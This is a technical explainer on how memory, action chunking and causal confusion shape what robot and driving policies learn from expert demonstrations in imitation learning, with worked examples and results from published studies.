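# How memory changes what a policy learns from demonstrations

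## Imitation learning and the forms of memory a policy can have

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person steering a robot by remote control, a driver whose car logs its camera images and steering angles, or another program that already does the task well. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars, robot arms and game characters, mostly where good behaviour is easy to show but hard to score with a formula, or where learning by trial and error would be dangerous.

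A policy trained by imitation can choose each action from the current observation alone, or it can also use a memory of earlier observations. Memory often supplies information that the task requires, but it also lets the policy predict the expert's actions in ways that stop working once the policy acts for itself. Much of the research in this area tries to keep the useful information while blocking those shortcuts.

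### Demonstrations, policies and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recording of an expert, divided into time steps. Each step $t$ contains an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image and the robot's joint angles, and the action $a_t$ that the expert took. A policy is a function that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. It is now nearly always a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and it often gives a probability for every possible action instead of a single choice. A rollout is an episode in which the trained policy acts, so its earlier actions affect what it observes later.

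Behavioural cloning treats all this as ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the two usual losses. If the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, training raises the log-probability that the policy assigns to the expert's choice. If the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, training shrinks the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded value. For a memoryless policy, which takes only the current observation as input, the log-probability version is

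$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

with the sum running over every step of every demonstration. A history-conditioned policy has the same objective with a longer input:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t-1}, \dots, o_{t-H+1}).$$

Here $H$ is the context length, the number of time steps the policy receives as input, and $H=1$ is the memoryless case. The demonstrations and the expert's actions are unchanged. Neither formula has a term for task completion.

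### When one observation is not enough

The usual argument for memory starts with driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a single frame from a forward-facing camera does not show how fast the vehicles ahead are moving. A van thirty metres ahead could be pulling away or braking hard, and the right response depends on which. Two frames taken a moment apart would distinguish the two cases. This problem is called partial observability. The world has a full state $s_t$, but the agent receives only $o_t = f(s_t)$, and $f$ maps many different states to the same observation.

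What does behavioural cloning learn in such a case? Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best possible imitator learns the expert's policy averaged over all the states that look the same:

$$\pi^{\text{imitator}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{expert}}(s) \mid f(s) = o\right].$$

A memoryless policy must give the same output for all states that look alike, so it minimises its average loss by matching the mix of actions the expert took in them. Suppose the expert braked in 30% of the recorded moments that look like the van picture and held speed in the other 70%. The best memoryless policy then brakes with probability 0.3, whatever the van is doing. With a squared-error loss, it would output the average pedal position, which may suit neither case. More data of the same kind does not help, because the lowest achievable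 imitation loss stays above zero whenever look-alike states occur and call for different actions, as *RAIL* (2026) notes.

Memory fixes this only if the missing fact appeared in an earlier observation. Weihs and colleagues illustrate their result with a corridor that has a goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the learner starts in the middle and sees only a few cells around itself. Trained by imitation, it steps left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. Memory would not help it choose at the start, because no observation has yet shown the goal. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes a similar task that a policy with memory can solve. An agent on a line must end up at $+1$ or $-1$ at step $L$, and the correct target appears once, at a random step between 1 and $L$. To succeed reliably, the policy needs a history of at least $L$ steps.

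*Gated Memory Policy* (2026) distinguishes robot tasks that need no memory, tasks that need memory within one attempt, and tasks that need it across attempts, such as judging the friction of a surface from repeated casts. It adds that even tasks that need memory don't need it at most moments, and that conditioning on the past at those moments may distract the policy from the current observation. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) both observe that leading robot policies typically act on the current observation alone.

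### What a policy can keep of the past

The simplest form of memory is a stack of frames. The last few observations are fed to the network together as one larger input, in full detail, and older ones are discarded. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) did this for a driving policy by stacking images along the channel dimension, much as a colour image stacks its red, green and blue layers.

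A recurrent network instead carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state $h_t$. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the new observation, $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, and the policy computes its action from $h_t$. Training determines what the numbers represent. The state can hold information from any earlier step, but only if that information survives every update in between. The LSTM and the GRU are the common designs.

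A transformer keeps past observations as separate entries in its context. At each step it computes attention weights, which set how much each entry contributes to the current output, so the policy can draw directly on a particular earlier moment. But every added frame means more entries to process, and a robot has only a fraction of a second to act. Torne and colleagues pre-trained their robot policy with six observations spaced one second apart and later extended this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. Their video encoder compresses the past frames before they reach the main network.

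A keyframe memory stores only keyframes, the moments in an episode that matter for later actions. In the system of Sobol Mark and colleagues, a vision-language model (a network that can answer questions about images) checks each frame against a short criterion written for the task, such as whether the robot has just pressed a button or opened a drawer. The policy reads the current observation and the frames that met the criterion. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) lists other systems, some of which select keyframes by events in the robot's own movement and others by progress through the task.

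Written notes reduce the past to text. Torne and colleagues split their policy in two. A high-level policy receives the current observation $o_t$, the task $g$ and the existing note $m_t$, and it produces both the next subtask $l_{t+1}$ and a revised note:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g).$$

The system updates a written note as the robot works. For example, a note that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet is later revised to add that it has picked up a bowl. The low-level policy, which moves the arms, receives the subtask and the recent frames but not the note. With this design, the system handled tasks that require up to fifteen minutes of memory, although a note about the bowl does not record the angle at which the gripper held it.

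### Why low error on recorded data can mislead

Any of these policies can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop evaluation runs the policy on recorded observations and compares its predictions with what the expert did. The predictions are never executed, so every observation comes from the expert's demonstrations. Closed-loop evaluation scores rollouts, in which each action the policy takes affects its next observation.

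The gap between them comes from distribution shift, the difference between the inputs in the demonstrations and those the policy meets in its rollouts. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has a view that a careful driver never recorded. The network's output may be poor on that view, which takes the car further off course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes, in expectation, over an episode of $T$ steps. Roughly, there are $T$ chances of a first mistake, and each may spoil all the steps that remain. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the error rate on the recorded data amounts to one mistake in ten episodes, while the bound allows ten mistakes in each episode.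 Some problems reach this worst case, but the damage is much smaller where a policy can easily get back on course.

A driving model's prediction error on recorded data can be a weak guide to how well it drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and drove them in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the models, squared steering error on ordinary recordings had a correlation of only 0.39, in absolute value, with the rate of completed trips. Two models had similar prediction error, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The networks had no memory, so this gap between prediction error and driving performance does not depend on history. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included two sideways-facing cameras, which supply views from off the expert's line.

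Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that the distance between planned and recorded paths was a poor predictor (rank correlation −0.36 over seven methods, where a perfect predictor would give −1). A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, did far better, at 0.90 over eight methods. These samples are small, and a score can rank systems well while hiding a weakness they share. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found such a weakness in turning at junctions. The plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's own turn samples, but in closed-loop simulators those four and two others passed only 36% of turns on average. Training longer on the logs does not reliably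 help either. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a longer run of offline imitation gave the best open-loop path error of its family but added the most at-fault failures in closed loop, although the change in the overall driving score was too small to measure reliably.

The standard answer is on-policy imitation, which trains on the learner's own rollouts using expert corrections or a comparison with expert behaviour. The best-known version is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It begins with behavioural cloning on expert demonstrations. The resulting policy then acts, and the expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would take. The labelled states join the dataset, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over at random steps, so that a weak policy does not spend its time in states that a better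 one would never reach. After enough rounds, some policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on states that the learners themselves visited and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

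Gao and colleagues applied the method to an open-source lane-keeping model that could barely turn. Further training on driving logs raised its pass rate on one simulator from 19% to 51%, and a closed-loop DAgger stage raised it to 76%. Without the samples labelled from the policy's own states, that final pass rate was 9 points lower, so those labels explain only part of the final gain. DAgger requires an expert who can label states on demand, and it requires letting an unfinished policy drive.

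### More history, better prediction, worse behaviour

Distribution shift affects every cloned policy, with or without memory. Wen and colleagues (2020) cited several earlier studies in which policies behaved best with a context length of one, even though longer contexts improved the likelihood of held-out demonstrations. This is unexpected, because a longer history brings the policy closer to the full state of the world. Overfitting cannot explain it, because an overfitted model does worse on held-out data.

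In their own tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the policy that predicted the expert's actions less accurately earned more reward. An ordinary history-conditioned policy predicted the expert's next action with a mean squared error of 0.00089 and earned a reward of 293. A second policy had the same history, but its training penalised it for retaining surplus information about the expert's previous action, to stop it from repeating that action (the copycat problem). Its prediction error was more than ten times higher, at 0.00948, and it earned a reward of 683.

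Access to past observations can also help a policy. In five of the six simulated robots in that study, adding one earlier observation to ordinary behavioural cloning raised the reward. In 2021, Wen and colleagues found that past frames could either help or hurt in the same driving simulator. When the policy received the car's current speed as an input, the single-frame version completed 42.7% of test episodes and the version with past frames completed 33.0%, though results varied widely between runs. When the researchers withheld the speed, the single-frame version completed 9.2% and the version with past frames completed 25.7%. The past frames made up for some of the missing speed information but held little else that the policy needed.

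## Behaviour that extends over time: what memory adds and what action chunks add

Two camera frames are usually enough to show the speed of the van ahead. Other demonstrated behaviour depends on much earlier events, or on something no camera records, such as which of two routes the demonstrator had chosen.

### Behaviour that depends on the past

Counting is the clearest case. In a simulated task from Sobol Mark and colleagues, a robot must put two lemons into a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon disappears from view once it is in the bowl, so the current image doesn't show whether the robot should fetch another lemon or press the button. Searching a row of drawers poses the same problem, because a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has already opened it. Returning an object to its origin does too, as in the push-and-return task of *Training and Evaluating Diffusion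 Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

*Chronos* (2026), which describes a robot policy that reads its full history, states the problem of look-alike observations in terms of histories. Two histories $h_t$ and $h'_t$ end in the same observation but call for different expert actions:

$$o_t = o'_t \quad \text{but} \quad \pi^{\text{expert}}(h_t) \neq \pi^{\text{expert}}(h'_t).$$

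Human demonstrators often meet this condition even when the task does not. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that an operator's next action may depend on the control device, earlier actions and how the episode has gone so far. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) add plans and personal habits such as handedness, which last for many steps and differ between demonstrations. For example, an operator may pause at a drawer handle to check the grip, or go round a block on the left when the right would do as well.

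The lemon task cannot be solved without memory, but a robot could open the drawer without the pause, so the policy needs memory here only to match the operator's timing. Even so, a policy that handles the pause badly can fail to open the drawer.

### A pause of twenty steps

Suppose the expert brings a gripper to the handle, waits 20 steps in front of an image that does not change, and starts to pull on the 21st. Each demonstration then contains 21 copies of the same image, 20 with the action "wait" and one with the action "pull". The best memoryless policy matches that mix and pulls with probability 1/21 at every step. The probability that it waits exactly $n$ steps before pulling is

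$$P(n) = \left(\tfrac{20}{21}\right)^n \cdot \tfrac{1}{21},$$

and the average of this distribution is 20 steps, the same as the expert's. The timing of any single rollout is another matter. The policy pulls too early in 62% of rollouts, waits exactly 20 steps in fewer than 2%, and is still waiting after 60 steps in about 5%.

Many systems take the most likely action instead of sampling one. Such a policy never moves, because the image stays the same and waiting remains 20 times as likely as pulling. It still predicts the expert's action correctly 95% of the time on the recorded pause.

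A policy that can count still frames reproduces the pause. A recurrent network could keep the count in its hidden state and pull when the count reaches 21. A policy that uses a stack of frames needs a context length of 21, because with 20 frames its input is identical at the last step of waiting and the step of pulling.

Real robots do get stuck this way. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that policies predicting one action at a time paused indefinitely in certain states. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained several policies to push a T-shaped block into place and left the operators' idle moments in the data. One of these policies, a recurrent network, stopped near the block and stayed there in 8 of 20 trials. So a network that is able to count does not necessarily learn to do so in training.

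The effect also appears in prediction error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a drawer-opening task in which the operators pause at the handle. It compares a memoryless policy with a delayed policy, which chooses each action from an observation several steps old. On a held-out demonstration, the two had similar errors except around step 80, when the operator paused and the memoryless policy's error was much higher. In rollouts, the memoryless policy departed from the demonstrated behaviour at this point and reached states outside the training data. If the delay is at least as long as the pause, the delayed policy can time the pull because its input still shows the approach to the handle.

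### What recurrence gained on human demonstrations

The best-known early evidence for memory in robot imitation is the robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues, which compared ordinary behavioural cloning with a recurrent version on simulated arm tasks. The demonstrations came from experienced operators, from six operators of mixed skill, and from programs that had learned two of the tasks by trial and error. The programs' demonstrations included rollouts from early in their training, when they mostly failed. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that received the exact positions of the objects.

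| Task | Source of demonstrations | Memoryless | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can (move a can to a bin) | programs | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Can | experienced operators | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Can | mixed operators | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Square (fit a nut on a rod) | experienced operators | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| Square | mixed operators | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| Transport (two arms hand over a hammer) | experienced operators | 17.3 | 71.3 |
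| Transport | mixed operators | 11.3 | 65.3 |
| Tool Hang (assemble a frame, hang a wrench) | experienced operators | 29.3 | 19.3 |

The gain was largest on the long Transport task, and on the two shorter ones it was larger when the data mixed several people's habits. This fits the idea that human actions depend on the past, but the comparison with machine-generated data is weaker evidence than it seems, because that data covered only the two easiest tasks, where there was little to gain. On Can, recurrence added 4 points with machine-generated data and about 5 with data from experienced operators, where no larger gain was possible. Only the data from mixed operators gave a clearly larger gain, 14 points.

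On Tool Hang, recurrence lowered success when the policies received object positions as input, but raised it from 20.0% to 67.3% when they worked from camera images. The researchers had tuned no settings on this task, which may explain part of the difference. All of these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, chosen by its success in rollouts.

The recurrent policy had a short memory because it trained on brief excerpts from the demonstrations, and at test time the program reset its hidden state after the same number of steps. Excerpts of 30 or 50 steps did not work significantly better than excerpts of 10. The gains in the table therefore come from memory of the last few moments of movement, and are not evidence that recurrent cloning can count ingredients or remember where a block started.

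### Predicting several actions at once

In 2023 two robot-learning groups made a different approach popular. Their policies looked at the present, or at a couple of recent frames, and predicted a whole stretch of future actions. Zhao and colleagues called their version ACT, for Action Chunking with Transformers, and used it on a pair of low-cost arms for delicate jobs such as slotting a battery into a remote control. Its basic cycle has four steps:

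1. At step $t$ the policy receives the camera images and joint positions.
2. It predicts the next $k$ actions together, from a learned distribution $\pi_\theta(a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1} \mid o_t)$.
3. The robot carries out these actions in order, and the policy receives no new observation meanwhile.
4. At step $t+k$ the policy receives a fresh observation and predicts the next chunk.

Training changes very little. Each recorded observation now has the expert's next $k$ actions as its correct answer instead of one.

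On two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations, average success rose from 1% at $k=1$ to 44% at $k=100$, which is two seconds of movement at 50 actions per second. It fell slightly at $k=200$ and $k=400$, where the policy carries out much or all of the episode from a single observation. The full system also smooths the transitions between chunks. It predicts a new chunk at every step, and the robot executes a weighted average of the overlapping predictions for the current moment.

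Chi and colleagues set three lengths separately that the basic cycle treats as one. Their policy reads the last $T_o$ observations, predicts $T_p$ actions and executes only the first $T_a$ of them before it predicts again. It produces each action sequence by starting from random numbers and refining them over many rounds, so different random starts can lead to different valid sequences. Executing eight actions per prediction worked best on most of their tasks.

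A chunk can reproduce the 20-step pause if it begins at the right moment. A 30-step chunk that starts five steps before the image goes still can contain five steps of approach, the 20 waits and the first five steps of pulling, all predicted from an image that clearly shows the approach. But if the previous chunk ends ten steps into the pause, the new chunk must start from the still image, which in the demonstrations is followed by anywhere from 0 to 20 further waits. The policy can only pick one of these continuations at random, so the total pause lasts between 10 and 30 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that chunking helps with a pause when the pause falls within a chunk.

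Committing to a plan works in much the same way. To push the T-shaped block from below, the robot can go round either side, and the demonstrations include both routes. A policy that samples each action separately may choose left, then right, then left again, making the arm jitter in front of the block. If it picked a side at random at each of eight steps, with both routes still open, all eight choices would match in only one of 128 attempts on average. A chunk of eight actions requires a single choice. Chi and colleagues found that their policy took each side about equally often and kept to one side within a rollout.

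Action chunking does not give a policy memory, because the input at the start of a chunk contains nothing from the previous chunk except the few recent frames the designer may include. The remaining actions in a chunk carry information forward from an earlier observation, but only until the chunk ends. One clear advantage over using a long history is that a policy cannot learn to copy past actions if its input contains none.

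### The price in reaction speed

At the end of a 100-step chunk, the ACT robot is acting on an image two seconds old. If someone has moved the battery in the meantime, the arm still goes to where the battery was. Liu and colleagues analysed this cost by comparing two policies with the same context length, one of which executes $h$ actions per chunk and the other $h+d$. They looked at the last action of the chunk, where the information is oldest. Let $\Delta$ be the prediction loss of the policy with longer chunks minus that of the policy with shorter chunks. In simplified notation, their result is

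$$\alpha_f - \epsilon_b(1 - Q_b) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \epsilon_f(1 - Q_f) - \alpha_b.$$

The policy with shorter chunks observes some recent states that the other does not, and $\alpha_f$ measures how much they help predict the expert's action. The policy with longer chunks can use older information, and $\alpha_b$ measures how much that helps. Each policy has to infer the states it did not observe. The two $\epsilon$ terms are the largest losses that wrong inferences can cause, and $Q_f$ and $Q_b$ are near 1 when the inferences are reliable.

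In a predictable environment, a policy can infer its current state from its starting state and the actions it has taken since. Then $Q_f$ is close to 1, the right-hand side falls to about $-\alpha_b$, and longer chunks do better if the older information matters at all. When chance events keep changing the state, the policy cannot infer the recent states. If the older information also matters little, $\epsilon_b$ is small, the left-hand side is positive, and shorter chunks do better.

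A toy experiment in the same paper shows both outcomes. The expert walks along a line of eleven positions and pauses for five steps in the middle. The environment blocks each forward step with a probability called the noise level. The table shows the distance between each policy's distribution of idle steps and the expert's, so lower is better.

| Noise level | 1 action per chunk | 5 actions | 10 actions |
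|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.03 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

The same reversal appeared on the block-pushing task. Without noise, the policy succeeded in 64.0% of trials when it executed its chunks in full and 48.9% when it predicted again after every action. Strong disturbances to the executed actions cut those figures to 13.0% and 29.5%.

Bidirectional Decoding is designed to get both benefits. At every step, it samples many candidate chunks from the trained policy. It favours those that agree with the chunk it chose one step earlier, and those that resemble the output of a well-trained model more than that of a half-trained one. Success when predicting at every step rose to 54.4% without noise and 31.7% with strong noise. In tests with a real robot and a cup that an experimenter pulled along on a string, the method succeeded at least twice as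 often as the alternatives, over 20 trials each. It still did worse than executing full chunks in the undisturbed simulation, and it roughly doubled the computing time. The method also uses a very small memory, storing the last chosen plan to stop the robot from switching between plans.

### Other reasons why chunks help

Pauses and plans do not seem to fully explain why chunks help. If they did, chunks would help most where the demonstrator's actions depend most on the past, but Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between the two across the 90 tasks of the Libero-90 benchmark. On several tasks, a memoryless policy predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as a delayed one did, and chunks still raised the success rate considerably.

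Part of the remaining benefit seems to come from limiting how errors build up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that action chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially even when the expert has no memory and only one way of doing the task. The proof assumes the physical system is open-loop stable, meaning that a small disturbance dies away when the robot continues its planned actions without correction.

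Lazzati and colleagues derived a related result for smooth, deterministic systems. In the worst case, a memoryless policy with a small error $\epsilon$ at each step loses performance in proportion to $2^T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. With chunks of length $k$, the loss is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}\epsilon$, as long as the predictions are accurate over the whole chunk. For $T=100$ and $k=25$, the growth factor drops from about $10^{30}$ to about 457,000. These are worst-case figures and a poor guide to how any particular robot will perform. Chunks reduce the growth because later actions in a chunk are based on an older observation, which contains less of the policy's own error and so looks more like the training data.

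A delayed policy gets the same bound, although it makes a new prediction at every step. On Libero-90 the memoryless policy succeeded in 68.9% of trials, the chunked policy in 89.2% and the delayed policy in 94.0%, so executing a sequence as a unit was unnecessary there. On robomimic's Tool Hang task the figures were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so a fixed delay recovered only about half of the benefit of chunking. Picking the delay at random at every step raised success to 71.8%. The proposed explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different distances in time, and that using all these predictions works like averaging several models.

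It is less clear how far the stability argument applies to real tasks. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors at individual states and measured whether they grew or shrank. Neither finishing the chunk nor replanning consistently shrank the errors, and replanning rarely reversed their growth. Some of chunking's success must therefore have causes other than stability.

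Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, could separate some of these causes because they generated their own demonstrations. Their scripted robot moves smoothly, varies its strategy and sometimes makes mistakes and recovers, much as human operators do. On two tasks, policies that predicted one action at a time failed almost completely, while those that predicted 25-step chunks worked. A shortage of data cannot explain this gap, because the simulator supplies unlimited fresh examples. They then had the script draw a new random plan at every step, which removed the dependence on earlier decisions. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so dependence on the past explains only part of the benefit of chunks in this setting.

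### Where chunks cannot replace memory

A chunked policy selects each chunk using only the observation at its start. If two histories end in the same observation, the policy has the same distribution over the next chunk after both, however long the chunks are. When the correct action depends on a fact that the current observation doesn't show, the policy can act correctly only if the current chunk began at an earlier observation that showed it.

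In the lemon task, the robot is over the bowl with an empty gripper twice, once after each lemon. If the two images match and a new chunk begins each time, the policy learns to fetch another lemon or press the button with probability 1/2 each, because the expert fetched a lemon the first time and pressed the button the second. The policy presses too early in half of its rollouts, adds too many lemons in a quarter and gets the number right in the remaining quarter. A single very long chunk could cover both lemons and the button, but the robot would then do the entire task without using any new images and would press the button even after a missed grasp.

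Searching needs memory for a similar reason. A single chunk could open every drawer in a fixed order, but the robot has to look into each one to know when to stop, and after each look it needs to know which drawers remain. In the push-and-return task, the robot can no longer see the block's starting place when it has to return the block. Short-context chunked policies could push the block back to one of the possible places, but they had no information about which one was right.

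Keeping to a plan is a milder problem. A chunk keeps the policy on one route until the chunk ends. By then the arm may be visibly on one side of the block, and the current image is enough to continue. If both routes still look open, the policy may switch to the other one in the next chunk. A long pause is harder because waiting 30 seconds at 50 actions per second takes 1,500 steps, far more than in the chunks that worked well in these experiments.

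These tasks need a policy with access to its past, and Sobol Mark and colleagues found that such a policy became more reliable when it predicted longer chunks. But a longer history also brings back the risk that Wen and colleagues found in driving. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the context of a block-pushing policy, success rose at first and then fell, while longer chunks kept helping. They suspected that the policy had overfitted to accidental features of the history. Park and Levine ruled out overfitting by using unlimited demonstrations. When they added the preceding 24 states to the input, prediction again improved, but performance in rollouts could still drop. They suggest that the policy may have learned to repeat the previous action, or that a larger input leaves more room for distribution shift, but their experiments do not show which.

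## Copying the previous action: the copycat problem and causal confusion

One of Park and Levine's two suggestions was that the policy repeats its previous action, which is the copycat problem. Wen and colleagues, who named the problem in 2020, proposed that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the expert's last action from its history.

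Both conditions are easy to meet. Drivers hold a pedal down for seconds at a time while the car records many frames per second, so nearly every recorded action equals the one before it. Even when the input doesn't include the last action, two consecutive frames usually reveal it. If the street looks the same in both, the car is stopped and the driver probably had a foot on the brake. A single frame seldom contains that clue, so a memoryless policy has much less opportunity to copy.

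### A stopped car at a traffic light

Wen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the demonstration lasts 500 steps. The light is red for the first 250, and the driver keeps the brake on. At step 251 the light turns green, and the driver switches to the throttle and stays on it.

A policy that copies the last action is wrong only at step 251, so it predicts 99.8% of the driver's actions. Another policy looks at the light but gets 2% of frames wrong, perhaps because of glare, so it predicts 98%. With the brake coded as 0 and the throttle as 1, their mean squared errors are 0.002 and 0.02. Behavioural cloning selects the copying policy because its error is ten times lower. Testing on a held-out recording would lead to the same choice, since that recording would also contain very few switches.

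In a rollout, the previous action is the policy's own. The copying policy starts with the brake on, receives two frames of a stationary street, and brakes again, 500 times in a row. The other policy presses the wrong pedal about ten times, but it drives off when the light turns green. If the copying policy samples its actions, it switches from braking as often as the driver did, once in 250 braking steps, so it eventually drives off, but at a random time unrelated to the light.

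A network could also use both cues, repeating the last action except when the light changes. This policy would be right at all 500 steps, and it would be able to drive. But once the network has learned to copy, learning about traffic lights improves its prediction on only one frame in 500, so there is almost no loss left to reduce.

In 2021 Wen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rough rule. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of frames at which a policy that receives only past actions mispredicts the expert, with an error of 1 at each such frame. Let $\pi_R$ be the policy that would earn the most reward in rollouts. Behavioural cloning prefers the copy whenever

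$$\text{MSE}(\pi_R) > \epsilon_{CP}.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.002, so the copy would lose its advantage only if the driver switched pedals more than ten times in 500 steps. The left side is rarely zero, because demonstrations contain noise, networks are hard to optimise, and the policy that earns the most reward need not match the expert exactly. The right side depends partly on the recording equipment, since doubling the frame rate halves the right side's value for the same drive. The rule does not prove that training ends in copying because, according to the paper, some other policy may have a lower error than the copy and also earn more reward.

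### Signs of copying in simulated robots

Wen and colleagues (2020) looked for copying in policies trained to control six simulated bodies from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test control methods. The experts had learned by trial and error and had access to the full state. The clones (the policies trained by behavioural cloning) received two consecutive observations, which contained joint positions but no velocities or external forces. A policy that mostly repeats itself should be easy to predict from its past actions, so they recorded rollouts of each clone and trained a small separate network to predict its next action from its previous nine actions alone. They did the same for the expert.

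The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six tasks. The prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.00860 for the expert on Hopper, and 0.018 and 0.693 on Humanoid. The table gives the expert's error divided by the clone's, followed by the average reward per episode for three kinds of clone and the expert. The recurrent clone received its observations in sequence rather than stacked together.

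| Task | Expert's error ÷ two-frame clone's | One frame | Two frames | Recurrent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | over 9 | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 587 | 565 | 367 | 4963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −79 | −64 | −75 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 363 | 592 | 190 | 2428 |

More predictable clones tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Humanoid and HalfCheetah are the extremes, with 11% and 61%. This is weak evidence, since there are only six tasks of very different difficulty. Ant also doesn't fit the pattern well, because its clone was highly predictable and still earned 75% of the expert's reward.

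Predictable actions can have other causes. A robot that has fallen over and lies still may produce very regular actions, so failure can cause repetition as well as result from it. A clone trained with a squared-error loss also learns the expert's average action for a given input, so it doesn't reproduce any random variation in the expert's choices.

Two further results make copying the more likely explanation. On Hopper, a small network predicted the expert's previous action from the clone's internal features and the current action with an error of 0.00038, compared with 0.005 from the current action alone. The clone's features therefore held far more information about the previous action than the current action did. Adding a penalty on this extra information and a limit on what the features could hold made rollouts less predictable and raised rewards on all six tasks. Without these changes,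 one Walker2d clone kept its right knee extended until it fell, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

These experiments suggest that copying keeps a policy from getting the full benefit of history. On Walker2d, adding the second frame cut the prediction error on held-out data by two thirds, but the reward rose only from 15% to 24% of the expert's. The experiments are poor evidence that history makes a policy worse overall, because the second frame lowered the reward only on Humanoid, and by less than the variation between training runs.

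Recurrence did not solve the problem, even though a hidden state of limited size might be expected to discard surplus information. The recurrent clone did about as well as the two-frame clone on two tasks and worse on the other four, and on Ant it fell far below the single-frame clone. The MuJoCo experts acted on the current state alone, unlike the human operators in robomimic, where recurrence mostly helped. Two frames therefore already supplied most of the information the learner lacked.

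Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 with camera images. In the CARLA driving simulator, the next action was easier to predict from past ones for a clone with history (an error of 0.0097) than for the expert (0.0160). On held-out recordings, the clone with history was more accurate than the single-frame clone on ordinary frames, but less accurate when the expert's action changed. Copying the previous action would produce this difference, and it is hard to see why ordinary overfitting would.

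Newer policies can instead depend too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on three robomimic tasks. Policies that output a single predicted action were again more predictable than the expert, but diffusion policies, like that of Chi and colleagues, depended on their past actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert did. Random sampling makes successive actions vary, which may explain part of this difference. But the diffusion policies also did worse with a long history than without one, and copying cannot be the reason if they copied less than the expert. So a lower success rate with history does not by itself show that a policy is copying.

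### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The copycat problem is one case of a broader failure that *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described a year before the copycat problem was named. The paper's example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives the whole image can predict braking from the light, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to use the pedestrian in the road. Both have a low training error. On the road, however, the network that relies on the light never starts braking, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only when the car brakes. This failure can occur in a network without memory because the image itself shows the previous action.

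De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The expert's action $A^t$ depends on some variables in the state $X^t$, such as the pedestrian, and not on others, such as the light. The previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence all of these variables. Because of this shared cause, the light and the braking are correlated in the recordings, although the light does not cause the braking.

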